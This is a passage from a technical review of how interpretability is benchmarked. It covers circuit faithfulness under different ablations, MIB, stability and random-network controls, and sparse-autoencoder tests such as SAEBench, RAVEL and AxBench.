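| Values from one other prompt (b = 1, s = 0, c = −3) | 1 × (4 − 3) = 1 | −3 | 4/8 = 0.5 |

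The same circuit looks worthless, good or mediocre depending on the ablation method. Mean ablation replaces activations outside the circuit with their averages. These preserve the signal that a name should come next, because every prompt contains it, so the test measures only whether the circuit can choose the right name. Zero ablation removes that signal, so it tests whether the circuit can do the whole task.

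*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found equally large shifts in real circuits. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then rescored the 26-head indirect object circuit in several ways. The original 87% score came from replacing whole heads' outputs with averages at every token position where the circuit does not use them. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of heads, the median score rose well above 100%. This result is awkward because the original explanation is about which heads pass information to which, and ablating edges tests that most directly.

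Scores fell when Miller and colleagues used values from individual prompts instead of averages, and fell again when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name above the right one. They point out that Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in their circuit, and might have included different edges, if they had happened to use one of these methods.

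A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues saw the same effect in the real circuit, which matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

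### Tests that a circuit can fail

A percentage also doesn't establish what score is good enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests with a definite result. Three of these tests are strict.

1. Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to score higher than the full model as to score lower.
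2. Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores.
3. Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should do more damage than removing an edge that it doesn't need. To find out how much damage that is, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and then remove edges from them.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
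|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Documentation completion | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the edges in two of the trained models' circuits with little effect on how well each circuit approximated its model. But these circuits were still far from random. A more lenient test compares a circuit's faithfulness with that of randomly drawn circuits, and the researcher can make it harder or easier to pass by choosing what kind of random circuits to draw.

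Passing the strict tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes when the data contain no strong evidence against it. It can therefore pass simply because the researcher tested too few prompts. But with very many prompts, even a trivial imperfection can make a circuit fail, unless the test allows some tolerance, as the equivalence test does.

### Networks with a known circuit

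Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing their methods on ground-truth models, such as the tiny transformers that Tracr compiles from short programs. One of these transformers, like the network in Khan and colleagues' benchmark, tracks the share of letters so far that are "x". An MLP marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks.

Even here, the correct circuit depends on the ablation. The head also reads the input directly, but only to get each token's position. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing this signal with its value from another input changes nothing, and the edge looks unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros destroys the information, so the edge becomes essential. Conmy and colleagues took the zero-ablation circuit as correct but searched for it using values from other inputs, and ACDC and two other methods failed to recover it fully. When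 Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, and adapted all the methods to edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

Networks compiled with Tracr have very unusual weights, so Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench in 2024 as a more realistic alternative. They assign the steps of a program to components of an ordinary transformer, then train the transformer to match the program when activations are swapped between inputs. Swapping an assigned component's activation should change the output exactly as swapping the corresponding value in the program would, and swapping any other component's activation should leave the output unchanged.

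A method that works on these networks might fail on a naturally trained model for several reasons. People have to write the programs, so the tasks are simple. InterpBench's training also prevents the other components from affecting the output, so its networks have nothing like the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. And ordinary training doesn't encourage a model to give each step its own component.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

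Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to set a common standard for naturally trained models with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). MIB has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular variable.

Both tracks use four tasks. The first is indirect object identification, with 40,000 sentences. The second is addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, with about 75,000 questions. The third has 260 multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt has already given. The fourth is ARC, which has 7,500 school science questions divided into easy and hard sets. Researchers had already studied the first two heavily, and Mueller and colleagues added the other two because those tasks had received little attention.

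The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small network that Mueller and colleagues trained in the style of InterpBench to perform indirect object identification with a known circuit. The benchmark uses each model only on tasks it can do, so GPT-2 Small is used only for indirect object identification. Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual versions to patch from, so everyone uses the same ablation. Researchers can develop their methods on public data, but the leaderboards rank methods on a private test set. For indirect object identification, this set contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

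In the circuit track, a method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. If f(k) is the rescaled faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means the method finds parts that help the model do the task. A CMD (circuit-model distance) near 0 means the method's circuits match the full model, so the method also has to find the parts that hurt performance, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads.

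Both scores depend very little on small circuits, because circuits with up to 1% of the edges make up only 1% of the range of k, while those with more than 20% make up 80%. In GPT-2 Small, 1% is about 325 edges. A method that needs 300 edges for a faithful circuit can therefore score almost as well as one that needs 100, although the smaller circuit would be much easier to understand.

The table shows some of the results. The first column measures how well a method ranks the edges of the known circuit above all others, where 1 is perfect and guessing should give 0.5. The other columns show CMD, so lower is better.

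| Method | Known circuit | Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| EAP with counterfactuals | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
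| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | not run |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best overall on both CMD and CPR. Several methods were almost perfect on the two well-studied tasks, but no method got a CMD below 0.18 on the hard science questions. Methods that search with counterfactual values have an advantage because the benchmark also uses counterfactual values to score circuits.

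Patching every edge sometimes worked poorly, even though it measures each edge's effect exactly. It is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples, and it ignores interactions between edges.

A method's score on the known circuit predicted its other results poorly. Patching every edge came last on the known circuit but first on GPT-2 Small. EAP with averages did better on the known circuit than EAP with counterfactuals, but its distance on GPT-2 Small was ten times larger. The columns use different measures, so the comparison isn't exact, but a researcher who chose a method by its score on the known circuit could choose badly for a real model.

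### Finding a variable

The second track tests claims about what a model represents. The researcher starts with a simple program for the task, such as an addition program with a "carry" variable. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 because 7 + 5 is more than 9. Changing the carry to 0, its value for 30 + 47, makes the program answer 32 instead of 42. The researcher then runs the language model on 17 + 25, but replaces the features thought to represent the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If the model also answers 32, the intervention counts as a match. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of interventions that match. For indirect object identification, the score is the error in the logit difference instead.

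These are results for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last column comes from RAVEL, an existing dataset about cities that Mueller and colleagues added to this track.

| Method | Position of the right option | Carry | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
| Selected coordinates | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
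| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) |
| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Whole activation vector | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

Distributed alignment search did best, but it had the considerable advantage of learning new directions in the activations by training directly on the score, while the next three methods only select from existing coordinates or features. SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation vector, which is disappointing for a tool meant to separate a model's concepts. No method found the carry convincingly, and on Gemma-2 the results were at chance. The models may add numbers without a carry, or represent the carry in a way that no set of directions captures.

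Other researchers improved on these results in a competition later in 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the most effective entries in the circuit track combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects. In the variable track, entries that used non-linear functions to extract the variable made substantial gains.

Those non-linear gains are hard to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that such methods can, in general, find an explanation even in a random network. If the function that extracts a variable is flexible enough, it can compute the variable on its own, which raises the score even though the model doesn't use the variable.

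### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if we can measure how well a circuit fits, several circuits may fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. When they ran every possible circuit on its own, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

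They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network, as MIB's variable track does. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

Slightly larger networks had far more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

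These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. The whole network qualifies as one of its own perfect circuits, so some of the 85 must contain others. But preferring the simplest circuit did not resolve the disagreement in these experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from the same research group, uses a tiny example to explain why.

In a simple example, the input X is 0 or 1, nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is "A or B". If a researcher sets ablated nodes to 0, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly. Minimality wrongly rules out {A, B}, which is the correct circuit because the model uses both nodes. It also gives no basis for choosing between {A} and {B}, since they play identical roles.

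More interventions solve the problem in this case. If the researcher forces A to 1, the full model outputs 1 whatever X is. The circuit {B} ignores A, so it wrongly outputs 0 when X = 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, and only {A, B} remains. But here the researcher knew which interventions to try. In a large model, backup routes may matter only on certain prompts, and finding the interventions that reveal them is an open problem.

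How much uniqueness matters is debatable. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be content with any circuit that allows this. They compare such circuits to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. This defence works only if the rival circuits also make the same predictions. In the example, {A} and {B} make different predictions as soon as someone changes A, and researchers often look for a circuit because they want to change its components. A safety team that disables {A} to stop a behaviour would find that the behaviour continues through B.

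### The same search, repeated

In a large model, where researchers can't count every circuit, they can repeat a search and see whether the result changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for EAP and EAP-IG on three standard tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They bootstrapped 100 new datasets by picking examples at random from the original, allowing repeats. They then compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either.

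The average index was 0.56. Two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges have this index, since 72/(72 + 28 + 28) ≈ 0.56. The circuits were more stable when the researchers paraphrased the prompts (0.80) and less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small.

Part of the variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of each edge varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its average. EAP's estimates varied more, often by more than their average.

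The choice of settings mattered even more than the data. Changing how EAP-IG combined its scores and what it patched in could produce two circuits in Llama with almost no overlap (an index as low as 0.09). But the circuits for indirect object identification were poor. They had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of the prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about how stable good circuits are.

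Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrapped datasets. They also warn that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally good. More data and better estimates can reduce instability, but researchers cannot decide between {A} and {B} without further interventions, however much data they have.

### Explanations of random networks

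One way to check an interpretability method is to run it on a network with random weights, which cannot have learned anything. If the method finds an explanation there too, its explanations of trained networks are suspect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares this test to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it had tested so many spots that some matched by chance.

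The paper proposes running each method on B random networks as well as on the real one and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is already below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers tried this on probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But they did not do significantly better on any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Apparently the words themselves carry enough information, and some of it survives a pass through random layers. In a similar test about geography, however, the last layers of Pythia-160M represented the locations of places significantly better than copies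 with random layers did.

Circuit researchers can apply the same test by searching for circuits in randomised copies of a model and comparing their faithfulness with that of the circuit found in the original model. This takes more compute than it does for probes, but the paper lists less demanding controls, such as shuffling the labels or randomising only one block of layers. It also argues that people who judge explanations purely by their usefulness need such controls, because a benchmark of usefulness can produce false positives too.

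### Does the circuit belong to the task?

A circuit could be faithful and stable because it contains parts that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks and five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the examples. They then ablated each circuit and measured the model's accuracy on that circuit's task and on the other tasks.

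| | Circuits of heads and MLPs | Circuits of MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples but not specific to the task, while circuits of neurons were the reverse. In one model, circuits of SAE features behaved much like circuits of neurons. Circuits of heads and MLPs also depended more on the attribution method than on the task. For the same task, those found with EAP-IG and with a second method, RelP, had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

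The study's design explains some of this. In the two Gemma models, more than 90% of the average EAP-IG circuit consisted of whole MLPs, which a model probably needs for almost any task. Li and Subramani also selected components rather than the edges between them, so two tasks that use the same components in different ways would look identical. Their results are a strong reason to doubt circuits that are lists of heads and MLPs, but a weaker one to doubt circuits made of edges.

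The way circuits are compared can also make them look similar. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs and compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The lists of the ten most important attention heads in each model's circuit had an average Jaccard index of 0.67, about the value for two lists that share eight heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by taking whichever head came first in the model. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.03. Groups of connections had an index of 0.16, about the same as for random selection.

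More encouragingly, they also found that the circuits for proofs combining several basic rules contained components that were not in the circuits for the separate rules. Ablating these components in the sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%. So a circuit can identify components that matter for one task but not for closely related ones, at least in a model with few connections and on a task that researchers designed.

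### What a circuit benchmark would need to measure

MIB measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes, using one kind of ablation, and tests whether a known circuit can be recovered in one network. The experiments above suggest that checking a claimed circuit takes more tests than these.

| Property | How to measure it | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness under different ablations | Score the circuit with zeros, averages and values from other prompts | The indirect object circuit's 87% moved above 100% or below 0% |
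| Faithfulness on individual prompts | Report the spread as well as the average | The same circuit matched GPT-2 Small on average but not on many sentences |
| Completeness | Remove the same parts from the circuit and the model, and force components to other values | {A} looks perfect although the model also uses B |
| Minimality | Compare each edge with edges from random paths | Two published circuits could lose a fifth of their edges with little effect |
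| Small size | Give circuits with under 1% of the edges more weight | Circuits of 100 and 300 edges get almost the same CMD |
| Uniqueness | Search for different circuits that score equally well | 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly in one tiny network |
| Stability | Repeat the search on resampled data and with other settings | The average overlap between repeated searches was 0.56 |
| Specificity | Ablate the circuits of other tasks as well | Another task's circuit did about as much damage as the task's own |
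| False positives | Run the method on randomised networks | Probes read sentiment from random copies of BERT about as well as from the real one |
| Fair comparison | Break ties at random and report the overlap expected by chance | An overlap of 0.67 between lists of heads fell to 0.03 |
| Transfer from known circuits | Build test networks with backup components, and check whether they rank methods as real models do | Patching every edge came last on the known circuit and first on GPT-2 Small |

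## What do benchmarks for features measure?

Most benchmarks for features measure how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does at tasks such as recognising a concept or changing one of a model's answers. Good results suggest that the features are useful, but an SAE can do fairly well with features that the model doesn't use. Researchers can't directly check whether the model uses them because nobody has a list of a language model's real features.

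### What the training scores miss

*SAEBench* points out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could score perfectly on both reconstruction and sparsity by storing a separate entry for every activation vector. Only one entry would be active at a time, and none would explain anything.

Real SAEs have a milder problem that researchers call feature absorption. Every text about pigs is also about mammals, so accurate features for "pig" and "mammal" would both be active on it. An SAE can reconstruct equally well with one fewer active feature by learning "pig", with the mammal direction mixed in, and "mammal, except pigs". The mammal feature is then inactive on text about pigs, but readers couldn't tell this from its label. Similarly, a feature for words that begin with S might be inactive on an arbitrary 5% of them.

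To find out how much a good reconstruction proves, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they knew:

x = Σ bᵢ · cᵢ · fᵢ

Here the fᵢ are 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 if not, and cᵢ is its strength. An average of 20 features are active at a time. The researchers trained SAEs of four designs on these activations, all with the right dictionary size and sparsity, and looked for dictionary entries that pointed in nearly the same direction as a true feature.

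When some features were much rarer than others, as is probably the case in real models, all four designs reconstructed the data about equally well, explaining about 71% of the variance. But the TopK design recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that lets the number of active features vary between inputs, recovered three of the 3,200 features, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

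The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, but that figure alone is weak evidence that their features are right. The recovery rates may not carry over to real models, which have thousands of dimensions and whose features tend to occur together.

### The eight tests in SAEBench

*SAEBench* therefore adds seven tests to the usual check of how well an SAE reconstructs activations.

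| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how well the model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations |
| Automated interpretability | how well a language model can tell from a feature's label where the feature is active |
| Sparse probing | how well a classifier recognises a concept, such as a profession, from one or a few features |
| Feature absorption | how often the main features for a word's first letter fail and others stand in for them |
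| Unlearning | how much dangerous knowledge of biology the model loses when researchers suppress features, without losing other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on, say, gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether removing the features for one class harms only the classifier for that class |
| RAVEL | whether changing features can alter one fact about a city or person and leave others alone |

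SCR automates the experiment in which Marks and colleagues made a classifier for professors and nurses ignore gender. A program chooses which features to remove, and the score is

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

Accuracy in the original experiment rose from 62% to 88.5%. If a classifier trained without the bias reached a hypothetical 95%, the score would be (88.5 − 62)/(95 − 62), or about 0.80.

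The developers trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features in nested dictionaries, reconstructed Gemma's activations slightly less well than several other designs. Yet they did best on absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL at the usual levels of sparsity.

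Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and label scores but made most designs worse on absorption and SCR. A researcher who looked only at the training scores would therefore have chosen a large dictionary of a design other than Matryoshka and got features with more gaps. Matryoshka SAEs' advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts like professions poorly.

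### Changing one fact and leaving the others

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which began as a separate benchmark, covers five types of entity, such as cities and Nobel laureates, with at least four attributes each. It tests a feature that supposedly represents a city's continent by giving the model "Paris is in the continent of" and replacing the feature's value with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". After the same replacement, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

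Cause is the share of prompts on which the intended answer changes correctly. Isolation is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. The final score is

Disentangle = ½ · (Cause + Isolation)

An edit that does nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Isolation of 1, so it scores 0.5. An edit that swaps everything about Paris for everything about Tokyo also scores about 0.5, with the two values reversed. A score of 0.6 is therefore only slightly better than the score of either edit.

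The benchmark holds out some entities and prompt wordings for testing, so a method can't succeed by memorising cities. Huang and colleagues got the best results on Llama2-7B with a version of distributed alignment search, the supervised method that also did best at finding variables in MIB. In *SAEBench*, a similar supervised method scored 0.87, while a standard SAE for Gemma-2-2B scored about 0.71. SAEs are also at a disadvantage because their reconstructions lose information, while the other methods in the original study lose almost none.

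### How reliable are the scores?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), one of the developers of *SAEBench*, later audited six of its tests. Chanin repeated each test five times on the same SAE to see how much the score varied by chance. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features and checked whether the SAEs that matched these features best got the highest scores. The second check wasn't possible for label scores or RAVEL, which need real language.

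| Test | Score of a standard SAE | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs | Rank correlation with match to known features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing, one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 | not tested |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.016 | not possible |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | not possible |
| SCR, removing 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
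| SCR, removing 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. With ten features removed, a perfect SAE built from the known features got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR also fell during training for two of four SAEs, as if training made them worse, and TPP did not correlate with how well SAEs matched the known features. With 500 features removed, both scores fell during training, though this is an extreme setting, and *SAEBench* based its main results on removing 20.

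Two of the five tests on which Matryoshka SAEs did best are therefore suspect. Their results on sparse probing and RAVEL are more trustworthy, and Chanin did not audit the absorption test. Smaller differences between designs are much harder to detect. When Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random starting points, a different variant scored best for each starting point on many of the tests.

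None of these tests checks whether another training run would find the same features. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when researchers train the same SAE again from a different random start. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that good results on functional tests do not guarantee reproducible features.

### AxBench and the simple alternatives

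*SAEBench* mostly compares SAEs with one another, so a design can rank first even if a method other than an SAE would work better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods. It used 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained it, and the Gemma models supplied ordinary texts. The test texts also included difficult negatives, which use a related word in another sense.

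Each method had to detect the concept in new texts and steer the model to bring it into its answers. The simplest rival, difference in means, needs only a subtraction:

direction = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on other texts

To detect the concept, Wu and colleagues measured how far a text's activations point in this direction. To steer, they added a multiple of the direction to the residual stream. GPT-4o-mini rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent English (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean

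3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one that leaves out the concept scores 0 even if it is otherwise good. The table shows averages over the four layers. Detection is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, the best finetuning method | – | 0.741 |
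| LoRA, finetuning with small added matrices | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

SAEs were far behind prompting and finetuning at steering. Much of their weakness at detection came from the labels, since choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so a score that high doesn't require much understanding of the model. The linear probe was almost the best method for detection but one of the worst for steering, so a good result on one task doesn't reliably predict a good result on the other.

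### Choosing better features

Wu and colleagues accepted that poor labels were partly to blame. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that most of the gap disappears if researchers choose features by their effect on the model's output. They found that the text that activates a feature is a poor guide to how well the feature steers. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results on labels.

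In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features by comparing them with the tags, such as "baseball", that people put on Stack Exchange posts. They removed features that had little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches for each forum. Features chosen with tags from several forums steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

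The comparison is biased towards the SAEs, because the LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen used only concepts for which they had found a good feature. Prompting also did better with these simpler concepts. The study is good evidence that SAE dictionaries contain some features that steer well, but it doesn't show that someone who needs a particular concept will find a feature for it.

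Other researchers have looked for shortcuts for choosing features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best strategy and suggests adding features whose directions resemble that of a trained probe. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that a feature's position relative to its neighbours in the dictionary partly predicts how strongly researchers must amplify it. On Qwen3-8B, this position helped predict only whether a feature could steer the model at all.

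### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on the practical safety problem of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). They trained classifiers on SAE features and compared them with linear probes on the model's own activations. The important test, according to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, used new kinds of jailbreak.

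The linear probes were nearly perfect, and the SAE classifiers did worse. Smith and colleagues had a plausible reason to expect the opposite. A probe that can use every dimension may rely on accidental patterns in its training examples, such as the wording of a familiar jailbreak, and a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do so. They concluded that linear probes work very well and take little compute, and they gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

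SAEs had little room to win on one task because a rival method was already nearly perfect, but other tests had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried situations where SAEs ought to help, such as when training examples were few or some had wrong labels. SAEs won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve the results. SAEs also seemed good at revealing accidental correlations in data, the problem in the professor and nurse experiment, until the researchers got similar results with simpler methods. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that an SAE repeatedly looked promising until they worked hard on the alternative.

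### Controls with random networks

Researchers have also tested SAEs with random controls like those for probes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that label scores can be about as high for an untrained, random network as for a trained one. *SAEBench* made a similar comparison on Pythia-1B with a different label test, and the trained model's features scored only slightly higher. As with the probes on BERT, information about the words survives the random layers, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to label. Label scores therefore measure whether someone can describe when a feature is active, and a feature can score well without being part of the model's reasoning.

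Sparse probing and SCR passed the same check, with clearly higher scores for the trained model. TPP scores were higher for the random model, though the developers warn that TPP scores are hard to compare between models.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random instead. In a "frozen decoder" SAE, the feature directions stay random and training changes only when each feature is active. In a "frozen encoder" SAE, the input pattern each feature responds to stays random, and training adjusts the feature's direction and threshold. In a "soft-frozen" SAE, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

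The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B. The rows come from different SAE designs and sparsity levels, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
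| RAVEL | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The soft-frozen results support this, but soft-frozen SAEs are far from random. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a lot, and its scores mainly show that features can be quite inaccurate and still score well.

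The fully frozen SAEs are a stricter control, and RAVEL scores still separate them from trained SAEs fairly well. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5, and the frozen decoder scores only 0.07–0.12 above that, compared with 0.22–0.24 for the trained SAE. Explained variance also drops sharply, although the experiment with artificial features showed that it can be high even when the features are wrong.

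Sparse probing does not distinguish the frozen-decoder SAE from the trained SAE, because the test uses only the features' activations, which the frozen-decoder SAE is free to learn. The frozen-encoder SAE scores 0.65, and *SAEBench* reports the same score for single coordinates picked from the residual stream in the same layer. Raw coordinates and a trained SAE therefore differ by only about 0.05, so scores that look high are easy to misread.

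### The comparisons a feature benchmark needs

A benchmark could report each SAE's position between a random control and the best simple method:

(SAE's score − control's score) / (simple method's score − control's score)

On RAVEL, a trained SAE scores 0.73, a frozen decoder 0.60 and the supervised method 0.87, so this measure gives the trained SAE 0.13/0.27, or about 0.5. For detection in *AxBench*, word counting can serve as the control and difference in means as the simple method. An SAE feature chosen with labelled examples then gets 0.003/0.028, or about 0.1, and one chosen by its label gets a negative score. These ratios are rough because some of the scores behind them come from different experiments, but they are more informative than 0.73 or 0.917 alone.

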